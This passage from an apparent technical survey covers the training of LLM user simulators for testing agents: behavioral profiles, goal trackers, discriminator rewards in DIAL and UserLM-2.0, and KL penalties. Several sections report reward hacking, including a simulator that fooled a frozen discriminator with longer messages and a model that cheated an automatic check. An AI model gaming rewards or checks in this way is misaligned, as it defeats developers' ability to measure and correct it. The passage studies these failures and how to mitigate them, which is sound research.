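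This works for chatbot conversations because the simulator can make up the details, but it can't do that when it plays a shop's customer. A customer exchanging a laptop has a particular order number and wants a particular replacement, and a simulator that invents either will leave errors in the database. For such tasks, a developer would have to give the simulated user a list of facts it can reveal but not change, and keep only the goals vague. UserLM-2.0 was trained without a database or tools, so it provides no evidence of how well that would work.

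Extraction also introduces errors. Real conversations should reach 100% coverage, since their own messages supplied the sub-goals. GPT-5.6-Luna, the judge for the final tests, measured 96.0%. Qwen3.5-9B, the cheaper judge used in training, measured only 85.6% on a different set of real conversations. Some of the shortfall comes from bad extraction and some from bad judging, but these figures don't show how much comes from each. A simulator trained to reach 100% with Qwen3.5-9B as judge would probably have to be more explicit than real people are. Gul and colleagues required only 85% coverage when choosing which version of the trained model to keep.

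### Copying how people write

An intent describes what the user wants but not how they go about it. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, extracted 7,275 behavioral profiles from WildChat to capture how users go about it. They added these profiles to the prompts of ordinary models, without training a simulator or optimizing one for difficulty.

GPT-4o read each user's conversations and wrote up to 15 instructions, with quotations from that user as examples. In one profile, the instruction is to show hesitation with "hmm", and the example is "hmm i think the older people". The quotation shows the simulator how much hesitation to express. The profiles also include demographic details, many of them guesses. For users who had stated such details themselves, the guesses were right in 170 of 264 cases.

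To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues took 600 real conversations and had GPT-4o write a task description from the start of each. GPT-4o then played the user twice, once with only the task description and once with the profile as well. GPT-4o also judged whether the simulated user matched the real one in five respects.

| Respect in which the users matched | Task only | Task and profile |
|---|---|---|
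| Personality and emotion | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Linguistic style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Giving and asking for information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pacing | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

Technical knowledge matched almost every time, which raises both averages. Over the other four rows, the match rate rose from 6.9% to 33.3%, but the judge could still tell the simulated user from the real one about two times in three.

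Even 33.3% may be too high. Zhu and colleagues built each profile from a user's whole history, then removed quotations from the test conversation. They kept the instructions, which GPT-4o had often written with that conversation in its input. Only 70 of the 600 cases had profiles built entirely from other conversations. In the other 530, the test partly measured how well a model can re-enact a conversation from a description of it.

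Setting test conversations aside before writing any profiles would avoid this, but 66% of the users had only one conversation, so most could not take part in the test. For UserLM-2.0, Gul and colleagues split the data by user rather than by conversation. Within each country, they assigned 90% of users to training, 5% to validation and 5% to testing, so no test user's habits should appear in the training data. However, WildChat identifies users only by scrambled IP addresses, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* treats its own user-level results from these logs with caution. A shop with customer accounts could split its users more reliably.

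### Real manners and written ones

Zhu and colleagues also tried the profiles on τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and six different models as the customer. They first had GPT-4o separate each task's facts and goals from its directions about the customer's manner, so they could change the manner without changing the task.

| Customer's manner | Airline success | Retail success |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench's own written directions | 48.7% | 61.4% |
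| No directions | 48.3% | 68.4% |
| Randomly assigned real profiles | 45.1% | 64.9% |

Real profiles lowered the agent's success by an average of 3.2 percentage points in the airline tasks and 3.5 in retail across six models. Averaging over six models reduces the noise, but drops this small could still be chance. When the team assigned profiles at random three times, each model's results differed by 8.0 points on average in the airline tasks and 5.9 in retail. Even without profiles, GPT-4o's airline result was 50% in one run and 42% in another.

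In retail, the written directions lowered the agent's performance twice as much as real profiles did, and some of that difficulty came from overacting. When told to be extremely distraught, Llama 3-70B produced stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the written directions and 514 without. A direction like "distraught" doesn't specify how strongly to express the emotion, so the benchmark's difficulty depends on which model plays the customer.

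Speaking styles taken from real users can also interfere with the task. The RealUserSim prompt gives the profile the highest priority, and in conversations that failed only when a profile was used, the simulated user often followed the profile at the expense of the task. One airline customer was supposed to cancel two named reservations and leave the others alone. With a terse profile, the simulated customer told the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four. Real customers are sometimes that careless, and a good agent would have checked. Another customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and never agree to cancel. With a hesitant profile, the simulated customer agreed to the cancellation at once, which was the simulator's fault.

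### Locking the goal and tracking it

Sharma and colleagues separate the user's goal from the tactics more strictly in StressSim, which does optimize difficulty. The optimizer can rewrite only the instructions about tactics. The simulator receives the goal and a record of progress toward it separately, so the optimizer can't edit them. A simulated user can still stray from the goal during a conversation, so StressSim also has a goal tracker.

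The tracker adapts a method from *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which was developed to keep simulators on task and didn't reward them for being difficult. Like Shim and colleagues' tracker, it follows each sub-goal separately, and a language model updates the status of each after every exchange. A task such as booking a flight starts as incomplete and can become attempted or complete. "Attempted" includes cases where the customer asks properly for something the agent's tools can't do. Background facts and rules of behavior, such as revealing little about oneself, start as aligned and become permanently misaligned if the simulator contradicts or breaks them once.

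StressSim marks each sub-goal as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or user error. The last status is especially useful with a hardened simulator, because a developer can withhold the simulator's reward when the agent fails because of the simulated user's own mistake. *ARGUS* (2026) decides who is at fault by what the user has said. When a customer's goal is to return shoes, the simulator is at fault if the customer says goodbye without mentioning the shoes or gives the wrong order number, but not if the customer asks to return them and the agent replies that the system is offline.

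Simulated users make many errors for trackers to catch. Mehri and colleagues examined about 50 conversations and sorted the simulators' failures into five kinds. The most common, at 33%, was mixing up parts of the goal, for example returning both items when one was meant to be exchanged. In another 23% of failures, the simulator contradicted facts it had been given, and in 21% it ended the conversation too early or never ended it. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) also describes simulated users who misread the agent, such as one who tries to book a restaurant again after the agent has confirmed the booking.

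Mehri and colleagues first showed the simulator the tracker's current statuses before each message, then fine-tuned small models on the resulting conversations, and finally used the statuses as rewards in reinforcement learning. On a hard set of booking goals, the share of goal parts that Qwen-2.5-7B satisfied rose from 61.3% to 75.4%. On τ-bench's retail tasks, it rose only from 82.0% to 83.2%. The simulators there already completed or attempted nearly all of their tasks, but they followed rules of behavior less than half the time, and training did little to change that.

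The tracker makes mistakes too. Ten annotators tracked 30 conversations by hand and agreed with the tracker on 85.7% of statuses, but on only 72.7% of those for rules of behavior. If disagreements were independent, a person and the tracker would agree on every part of a five-part goal less than half the time (0.857⁵ ≈ 0.46). A hardened simulator can benefit from any of its own mistakes that the tracker misses.

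### Goals and feelings inferred afterwards

Splitting a written goal into parts is relatively easy. In the same study, GPT-4o's lists of parts had an F1 of 96.6 out of 100 against handmade lists. Inferring a goal from a finished conversation is harder, because people often decide what they want as they go. In one of Gul and colleagues' examples, a person asks whether quantum mechanics challenges Einstein's determinism, then whether this means determinism is refuted, then whether any of it matters for philosophy. Extraction turns the last question into a sub-goal, so the simulated user starts out planning to ask it, even though the real person may have thought of it only after reading an answer.

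Goals taken from a difficult user's logged conversation can include reactions to the agent's mistakes. Suppose a customer demands a supervisor after the agent cancels the wrong order. If the extracted intent includes speaking to a supervisor, the simulated customer will demand one even when the agent has done nothing wrong. A developer can reduce the problem by separating what the customer wanted at the start from how they reacted later, but the log doesn't always show which is which.

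Knowing what users were thinking would help, but the logs don't record it. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators for realism, not difficulty, to write a private thought and a rating of the assistant before each message. To get thoughts for the logged users, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the conversation, including the message the user went on to write, and asked it to work backward to the user's state of mind just before. These thoughts are plausible explanations of the messages, but nothing in WildChat can confirm them.

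The simulators' ratings were compared with real ones on 909 conversations that people had scored. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings produce the same order, was between 0.38 and 0.40 for the trained Gemma simulators and between 0.24 and 0.34 for untrained versions of the same models. The invented thoughts therefore contain some information about how satisfied people were, but far too little to replace their opinions.

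A simulator can have a correct goal and true facts and still behave unrealistically. Gul and colleagues gave every simulator they tested intents from real conversations, yet only 10.2% of GPT-5.6-Sol's conversations passed as human on at least one of their three detectors. *MIMESIS* (2026) compares a person and a simulator in the same retail task, in which a customer who is reluctant to give personal information wants to replace a desk lamp with the cheapest one available. The person questioned the agent's request for identification, then provided it and continued with the exchange. The simulator, MIMESIS-9B, kept refusing and asked for a transfer.

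Such a refusal would earn reward for a simulator optimized to be difficult, and a goal tracker might not flag it. Under a rule like the one in *ARGUS*, the goal counts as stated once the customer has asked for the cheapest lamp, regardless of what happens next.

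## Training a discriminator on real and simulated conversations

A discriminator learns from examples of real and simulated conversations, so it can detect an implausibly long refusal without a rule about how soon people relent. Any behavior that distinguishes simulated users from real ones can lower the simulator's reward.

Two recent systems, DIAL and UserLM-2.0, use discriminators this way with large language models. Both optimize for realism, and neither rewards the simulator for making the agent fail.

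### What the classifier's output measures

The training objective for such a classifier is usually binary cross-entropy, which rewards high probabilities of "real" for real conversations and low ones for simulated conversations. Suppose a conversation $x$ has frequency $a$ in the logs and $b$ in the simulator's output. If the two groups are the same size and the classifier gives $x$ the probability $D$ of being real, $x$ contributes

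$$a\log D + b\log(1-D)$$

to the objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives $a/D=b/(1-D)$, so the best value is $D=a/(a+b)$. This is the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues proved.

The log-odds of that output are more useful than the probability itself, because the denominators cancel:

$$\log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{sim}}(x)}.$$

An ideal classifier therefore reveals how much more often people produce a conversation than the simulator does, although nobody has calculated either frequency. Reversing the sign and averaging over simulated conversations gives

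$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{sim}}\left[\log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{sim}}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{sim}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)}\right]=\text{KL}(p_{\text{sim}}\,\|\,p_{\text{real}}),$$

the KL divergence from simulated to real behavior. A simulator that earns the log-odds as its reward is reducing that divergence, as *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) shows for imitation learning in general.

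Suppose 20% of real customers give an order number in their first message, 80% of simulated ones do, and the two groups are otherwise identical. A conversation that opens with the number gets $D=0.2$ and log-odds of −1.39, and one that doesn't gets $D=0.8$ and +1.39. The average over simulated conversations is $0.8\times(-1.39)+0.2\times1.39=-0.83$, so the divergence is 0.83 nats. The reward pushes the simulator to give the number in its first message less often, and this pressure disappears when the rate falls to 20%.

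In this direction, the divergence heavily penalizes a simulator for doing things that people rarely do, but hardly penalizes it for leaving things out. If a tenth of real customers are furious, a simulator that is never furious but copies everyone else perfectly has a divergence of only $\log(1/0.9)$, or 0.11 nats. That suits a developer who wants a simulator to specialize, but it makes a good score poor evidence that the simulator's behavior is varied.

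### Where a classifier trained on finite data departs from this

The derivation assumes unlimited data and a classifier that can represent any function. With a few thousand conversations, a classifier can separate the groups very well and still give badly wrong log-odds. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that this typically happens when the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats. In their example, a classifier with only one parameter to learn compared two bell curves, one extremely narrow and one broad, and its estimate was far off even with 10,000 samples. Once a classifier separates nearly every example correctly, its training loss is close to zero whether the true ratio is large or enormous, so the data do little to distinguish the two cases. Adding data helps slowly, since the error in this example fell only linearly as the sample grew exponentially.

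The divergence between simulated and real conversations can easily reach 20 nats, because it adds up over words. If a simulator's word choices diverge from people's by an average of 0.1 nats per word, the total reaches 20 nats after 200 words.

The number of real conversations also limits how large a divergence any classifier can guarantee. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) shows that, without further assumptions, someone who knows one distribution completely but has only $N$ samples from the other cannot guarantee with high confidence that the KL divergence is larger than $\log N$. If one real customer in $N$ behaved exactly like the simulator, a sample of $N$ customers could easily contain none of them, yet their existence would keep the divergence to at most $\log N$. For the 3,200 real conversations in UserLM-2.0's first discriminator training set, the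 limit is 8.1 nats, and fifty times as many conversations would raise it by only 3.9 nats.

Log-odds of −30 show that the classifier is confident, but they aren't a measurement of the actual odds. The score may still rank conversations usefully, and some training methods need only a ranking.

Two other departures come from training. A classifier can memorize a small set of real conversations, so Goodfellow and colleagues alternate brief updates of the discriminator and the generator. The classifier's ratio also describes the simulator as it was when the classifier was last trained, so a large update to the simulator makes the ratio out of date. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained for too long against an old discriminator can collapse into producing nearly the same thing every time.

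### From chatbot replies to simulated users

Goodfellow and colleagues' generator made images, so they could calculate how a small change to each pixel would change the discriminator's score and adjust the generator accordingly. That calculation doesn't work for text because words are discrete choices. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) used reinforcement learning instead. The model wrote a reply in a conversation, a discriminator estimated the probability that a human had written it, and that probability became the reward.

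A single score for a whole reply doesn't separate its good words from its bad ones. In an example from "Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation", the model answers "what's your name" with "I don't know", and the bad score penalizes "I" as much as the other words, though "I" is a good start. The paper tests two ways to score partial replies. One completes each partial reply five times and averages the scores, which is slow. The other trains a discriminator on partial replies, which is faster but less accurate.

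Training was also unstable, and the model's perplexity on real text rose sharply after a few hours. Once the discriminator could identify all of the model's replies, the model's only feedback was that its replies were bad, and it had almost no chance of producing a good one by accident. Li and colleagues fixed this by also training the model on human replies during this process.

Two years later, *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) described the benefits of adversarial fine-tuning for text as unclear, since the results were comparable to or worse than those of ordinary language models. The method fell out of use but has recently returned. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, trains a small model to imitate a larger one, using a discriminator that keeps learning alongside the small model. The models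 that adversarial training starts from have improved since 2017. A large model fine-tuned on real users' messages already writes some messages that a discriminator accepts, so it can learn from those successes.

### DIAL: replacing the two worst messages

In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) built a simulator of people who use Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. Most of the team work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Unlike most researchers, they had a large set of logged conversations with the same kind of chatbot they wanted to test.

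The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on up to 160,000 sessions from users who had agreed to research use. The simulator reads a profile of the user, summaries of earlier sessions and a summary of the session it is re-creating, then predicts the user's next message. Fine-tuning made the simulated users much less agreeable than those played by models that weren't fine-tuned, but also repetitive. In real sessions, 87% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 78% for the simulator trained on 40,000 sessions and 73% for the one trained on 160,000.

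Each round of DIAL begins with the current simulator holding a batch of conversations. The team then trains a discriminator, based on Llama-3.1-8B, on those and on real ones. It reads the conversation from the start and outputs a probability $p_t$ after each user message that the session is real. The reward for message $t$ is the change in log-odds:

$$r_t=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}-\log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}.$$

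If a message lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.30, its reward is −1.25. A drop from 0.99 to 0.97 gives a similar reward, −1.12, because near certainty even a small change in probability reflects strong evidence. The rewards add up to the total change in log-odds over the conversation. With an ideal discriminator and the same chatbot in both groups, they therefore divide the log ratio from the derivation among the individual messages. This solves Li and colleagues' problem for messages, though not for individual words.

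DIAL then takes the two messages with the lowest rewards in a conversation and has the simulator write eight alternatives to each. The discriminator scores the alternatives, and the best one is paired, as the "chosen" message, with a rejected message. The team keeps only pairs in which the chosen message's reward is positive and the rejected message's is negative.

The simulator learns from these pairs by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a way of training a model on pairs of responses without running reinforcement learning. For a chosen message $u^+$ and a rejected message $u^-$ at the same point in a conversation, the loss is

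$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(u^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(u^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the simulator in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the simulator from the previous round, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The team set $\beta$, which scales the comparison, to 1. At the start the two simulators are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen message and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22.

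The next round trains a fresh discriminator on only the newest simulator's conversations. A round takes about 2.5 GPU-hours, compared with 55 for the original fine-tuning. The team argues that working in rounds prevents the simulator from exploiting the discriminator, because the pairs are fixed before training begins. Working this way should at least limit the damage from any one discriminator. But the chosen message is still the one this discriminator scores highest out of eight, and the team didn't compare DIAL with continuous reinforcement learning.

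After three rounds, 84% of two-word sequences were distinct, close to the human figure. New discriminators were also less accurate. At the tenth turn, the correlation between their labels and the true labels fell from 0.80 for the fine-tuned simulator to 0.34 for the third-round simulator.

| Simulator | People picked out the real session | Correlation with real failure rates | Divergence in kinds of failure (nats) |
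|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 67% | .528 | .671 |
| DIAL, round 1 | 64% | .685 | .630 |
| DIAL, round 2 | 56% | .818 | .318 |
| DIAL, round 3 | 55% | .781 | .148 |

In the human test, annotators saw a real session and a simulated one side by side and had two minutes to pick the real one, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The four annotators didn't know which session was which, but all came from the team and had used the simulators before. Familiarity with a simulator's quirks may have made them harder to fool than outsiders, but independent judges would be more convincing. With only 100 judgments per simulator, the fall from 67% to 55% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so it could be due to chance.

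The correlations are more relevant for testing an agent. The team ran the simulators against 14 versions of the chatbot, measured how often each version's messages had a problem, such as repeating a question or dismissing someone's distress, and compared these rates with those in real use. A correlation of .818 means that the simulator ranked the versions roughly as real users' sessions did. An appendix gives .830 for the same simulator. With only 14 versions, though, the 95% interval runs from about .51 to .94, and the interval for the fine-tuned simulator's .528 runs from about 0 to .83. The slight drop in round three is much smaller than this uncertainty, and that round best matched the kinds of problems seen in real use.

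GPT-5 flagged the problems in both real and simulated sessions. A person who checked 100 of the real sessions agreed with only 45% of the problems it had flagged there. Some of the correlation might therefore come from GPT-5 making the same mistakes in both.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues also replayed an experiment in which an attempt to reduce the chatbot's problems had backfired. In simulation, problems rose in all three models tested. In real use, they clearly rose in one model, from 2.71% to 3.56% of messages. They also rose in another, but not by a statistically significant amount, and fell slightly in the third, from 1.54% to 1.42%. The simulated and real changes were therefore in opposite directions for the third model, although the team calls the directions consistent. This test used the simulator from before any DIAL training, so it supports fine-tuning on real sessions but did not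 evaluate the discriminator.

### UserLM-2.0: a small classifier, retrained every 25 steps

Gul and colleagues use the discriminator in continuous reinforcement learning. Their simulator is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, and their discriminator is the 395-million-parameter ModernBERT-Large. In each training step, the simulator holds eight conversations for each of 64 task intents, with Qwen3.5-9B as the assistant. Training then makes the conversations that score above the average for their intent more likely.

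The reward for a conversation is

$$r=r_{\text{quality}}\cdot(r_{\text{coverage}}+r_{\text{naturalness}}+r_{\text{termination}}).$$

Coverage ranges from 0 to 1, and naturalness is the discriminator's reward, either 0 or 1. Termination is 0.2 if the user ends the conversation after conveying everything, −0.2 if the user ends it too early, and 0 if the user never ends it. Quality is normally 1, but it drops to 0 and cancels the other terms if the user copies the intent, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts writing the assistant's part.

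Suppose one simulated user conveys all five sub-goals in the style of a polished memo and then ends the conversation. Its reward is 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2. Another writes like a person but mentions only four of the five before ending the conversation, so its reward is 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6. A simulated user that writes naturally can therefore omit a sub-goal and still score higher than one that is complete but unnatural. The maximum reward, 2.2, requires both naturalness and completeness.

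Gul and colleagues retrain the discriminator after every 25 steps. When the discriminator was fixed, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages. Half the intents in the retraining data come from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier in training, including the data for the first discriminator. The older data discourage the simulator from returning to tactics that earlier discriminators had learned to detect. They tested each discriminator on conversations from every stage of training and found that retrained discriminators still recognized the early simulations. The simulator also continued to fool the old discriminators as it learned to fool new ones.

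In the final test, each simulator held four conversations for each of 2,000 intents. A conversation was valid if it passed the quality check, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the sub-goals, and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors.

| Source of the user's messages | Coverage | Passed for human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
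| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0 after fine-tuning only | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real people | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

Real people score 80.2%, which is a practical ceiling because part of the shortfall comes from the extraction and judging errors described earlier. Fine-tuning alone reached 27.8%, so the discriminator accounts for only part of the rise from 14.1% to 46.2%. Most of the improvement after fine-tuning came from conveying the task and ending properly. The naturalness reward also helped, since the share passing for human dropped to 42.0% without it.

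The simulator did less well against the separate detectors. During reinforcement learning, its average score from Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, rose from 50.7 to 59.2, but its average from a detector trained on all the simulators in the study fell from 50.7 to 36.1. For the strictest test, the team trained a new detector on each simulator's own conversations. The average probability it gave that the user was real fell from 25.3% to 9.4%, compared with 96.4% for real people. If the simulator had matched the logs, this detector could only have guessed. Reinforcement learning therefore made the simulator better at its task and at passing a general detector, but easier for a specialized detector to identify.

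Long tasks are still difficult for UserLM-2.0. With one sub-goal, 91% of its conversations were valid, but with seven, only 12.6% were. Simulated users also needed a median of 59 words to convey a sub-goal, while people needed 34. The model is small, so 100 valid conversations cost about $0.11, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6-Sol.

### Choosing what the discriminator reads and how to use its score

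The two systems made different choices at nearly every point.

| | DIAL | UserLM-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of discriminator and simulator | 8 billion and 70 billion | 395 million and 8 billion |
| Discriminator reads | Both sides of the conversation | User's messages and the intent |
| It scores | Each user message | The whole conversation |
| Reward | Change in log-odds, used to rank alternatives | 1 or 0 |
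| Retraining | Each round, on the newest simulator only | Every 25 steps, half on older data |

A discriminator needs to read the agent's messages to judge whether a customer has reason to be angry, but showing it both sides works only if the agent in the logs writes like the one used in training. DIAL's chatbot presumably does, and UserLM-2.0's assistant did not. A possible compromise is to replace each of the agent's messages with a note of what it did, such as "asked for ZIP code" or "cancelled the wrong order". Nobody appears to have tested this with simulated users, but *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) used a similar method when training models to write stories. The discriminator saw short descriptions of the stories instead of the full text, to keep it from relying on superficial differences such as length or formatting.

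A discriminator can score whole conversations or single messages. Scoring each message helps identify where the simulator went wrong, which is useful in a conversation of twenty turns. But first messages contain little evidence. After DIAL's third round, the discriminator's labels at the first turn had a correlation of only 0.06 with the true labels. Some failures also appear only across several messages, such as a user making the same complaint in five different ways. DIAL's discriminator can catch these because it reads everything up to the message it is scoring.

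**Binary or continuous.** This choice matters most once a simulator specializes in difficult conversations. In the earlier example, where 5% of real conversations are difficult, a perfect copy has log-odds of −3. Suppose the simulator adds a stock phrase that lowers the log-odds to −5, while gibberish gets −15. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, list common ways of converting log-odds into rewards, and several of them can hardly tell the three apart:

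| Reward | Perfect copy | With stock phrase | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if $D>0.5$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $D$ | 0.048 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.049 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| $\log D$ | −3.0 | −5.0 | −15.0 |
| Log-odds | −3.0 | −5.0 | −15.0 |

Log-odds preserve the differences. If training compares eight conversations about the same intent and all of them are difficult, the −3 they share also cancels out, so the simulator isn't penalized for being difficult. But log-odds have no lower limit, so one absurd conversation can dominate an update, and a classifier estimates very negative values least accurately. A developer could set a floor at about $-\log N$, since $N$ real conversations can't support a more extreme estimate. For 3,200 conversations, the floor is about −8, which still separates all three cases.

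A binary reward is useful in ordinary training because a conversation that scores 0.51 earns as much as one that scores 0.99, so the simulator isn't rewarded for fitting the quirks of one discriminator ever more closely. This suits UserLM-2.0, which is meant to simulate typical users, whose conversations should often score above 0.5.

A small discriminator takes little compute to retrain, but a larger simulator can quickly learn to fool it. A large discriminator may memorize a few thousand conversations, so developers should test it on conversations it hasn't seen. How often to retrain depends on how quickly the simulator changes. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), the model in training learned to exploit a frozen discriminator through the length of its answers, until the discriminator scored human answers above the model's in only 7.6% of comparisons, where guessing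 would give 50%. Constant retraining can destabilize learning because the reward keeps changing. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), which trains a model to accompany musicians, found this problem and adopted an adaptive schedule for the discriminator's updates.

### Adding a reward for the agent's failure

Both systems aim for a simulator that the discriminator can't distinguish from real users, but rewarding the simulator when the agent fails changes that goal. If the simulator earns the discriminator's log-odds that a conversation is real, plus a bonus whenever the agent fails, its best strategy in theory is to produce failing conversations more often than real users do, while keeping the relative frequencies of different failing conversations the same. An ideal discriminator would detect the surplus, so accuracy near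 50% no longer indicates success. The developer has to find out whether the discriminator is responding to how common the difficulty is or to something no customer would do.

Adding the two rewards together would again let the simulator trade realism for difficulty. Suppose a developer adds a fourth term to UserLM-2.0's sum, worth 1 if the agent fails. A customer who conveys everything in robotic prose and makes the agent fail would score 1 + 0 + 0.2 + 1 = 2.2. A perfectly natural customer whom the agent serves correctly would also score 2.2 (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0).

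Damani and colleagues instead multiply the discriminator's probability by the result of an automatic check, which is one if the output passes and zero if it doesn't. Neither score can make up for a low value of the other, and there is no weight to tune. On a bug-fixing task, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and the model's edits were about as small as human programmers'. Training on the check alone also raised accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite the whole program.

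In another experiment, closer to the hardened simulator's problem, they gave a model number puzzles and a check that it could cheat. Training on the check alone led the model to cheat. Multiplying the check's reward by the discriminator's raised true accuracy from 20% to 60% with very little cheating, because the human solutions contained no such cheating. The script that grades an agent has a similar flaw, since it records a failure even when the simulated customer caused it. The analogy is imperfect because real customers do sometimes give the wrong order number, so a discriminator will accept some conversations in which the simulator is at fault.

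For a hardened simulator, the product would be the discriminator's probability when the agent fails and zero when it succeeds. The discriminator then has to judge only failed conversations, so the developer could train it on failures from the logs. That would remove much of the penalty for being difficult, but it requires enough logged failures, including those that were the agent's fault.

Multiplying the realism and failure rewards gives the simulator less to learn from when the agent is good. If the agent succeeds in 95% of conversations, it will succeed in all eight conversations in a group about two-thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Every conversation in those groups gets zero reward, so the simulator learns nothing from them about difficulty or realism. If the rewards were added instead, it would still learn to sound human. One way to avoid this problem is to train for realism first,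 as DIAL and UserLM-2.0 do, and add the failure reward once the simulator already behaves like a person.

Optimizing the simulator to find failures also pushes it toward conversations that are rare in the logs. On these, the discriminator is likely to be confident and its log-odds unreliable, so it gives the least guidance where strange behavior is rewarded most. Retraining helps it recognize each new kind of strange behavior, but can't supply real conversations that don't exist. This kind of discriminator also doesn't determine whether the simulated user or the assistant caused a failure. The quality term in UserLM-2.0's formula would be a natural place to add a goal tracker's assessment of that.

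## Penalizing distance from a base user model

A KL penalty, unlike a discriminator, needs no retraining. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the base user model and lowers the simulator's reward when it writes text to which the copy assigns low probability. Most of the evidence for this method comes from board games and driving, where the reward is for something people also want, such as winning or arriving safely. A hardened simulator is instead rewarded when the agent fails, which few customers want.

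### The objective and its optimum

Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of rollout $x$ when the base user model talks to the agent, and $p(x)$ its probability when the hardened simulator does. Let the difficulty $d(x)$ be 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it succeeds. The simulator then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[d(x)]-\beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0),\qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right].$$

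The weight $\beta$ is the number of additional failures needed to offset one nat of divergence from the base user model. The agent and its tools respond in the same way to the optimized and base user models, so their probabilities cancel in the likelihood ratio and only the user's messages affect the divergence.

The best simulator has a simple form. Define

$$p^*(x)=\frac{p_0(x)\,e^{d(x)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_x p_0(x)\,e^{d(x)/\beta}.$$

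Taking logarithms gives $d(x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}+\beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the simulator. The second is at most zero and equals zero only when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum.

Failing conversations therefore become $e^{1/\beta}$ times as common relative to successful ones, and nothing else changes. If hesitant customers account for a third of the failures with the base model, they still account for a third after hardening. For an agent that fails 20% of base users, the formula gives these results:

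| β | Extra weight on failures | Agent's failure rate | KL from the base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ×2.7 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | ×7.4 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | ×55 | 93% | 1.27 |
| Approaching 0 | No limit | 100% | 1.61 |

The last row is the base distribution conditioned on failure, and its distance from the base model is $\log(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$ nats. If the base model were a perfect copy of a shop's customers, this simulator would play exactly the customers the agent fails, in their real proportions. Moving further from the base model would not raise the failure rate, because the agent already fails every time.

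The limit on the distance from the base user model depends on the agent. For an agent that fails 1% of base users, the limit is 4.6 nats, and at $\beta=0.25$ the failure rate rises to 36% rather than 93%. With a fixed $\beta$, the simulator therefore becomes gentler as the agent improves.

The table also assumes that the user's messages alone decide whether the agent fails. But an agent may fail once and succeed the next time with the same messages, so the simulator can only favor messages that make failure more likely. Suppose 90% of base users write clear requests, which the agent gets wrong 15% of the time, and 10% write ambiguous ones, which it gets wrong 65% of the time. The overall failure rate is again 20%. At $\beta=0.25$, ambiguous requests rise to 45% of the total, but failures rise only to 38%. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the simulator writes only ambiguous requests, and the clear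 writers whom the agent also fails disappear. When the agent is inconsistent, a very small $\beta$ therefore no longer gives a fair picture of the customers it fails.

### Games and driving

Researchers first used this objective to make strong game-playing programs behave more like people. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, studied several games, including a version of the board game Diplomacy in which the seven players cannot negotiate. They trained a model to imitate human players, then searched for moves that maximized the expected score minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from that model. (Their $\lambda$ plays the part of $\beta$.)

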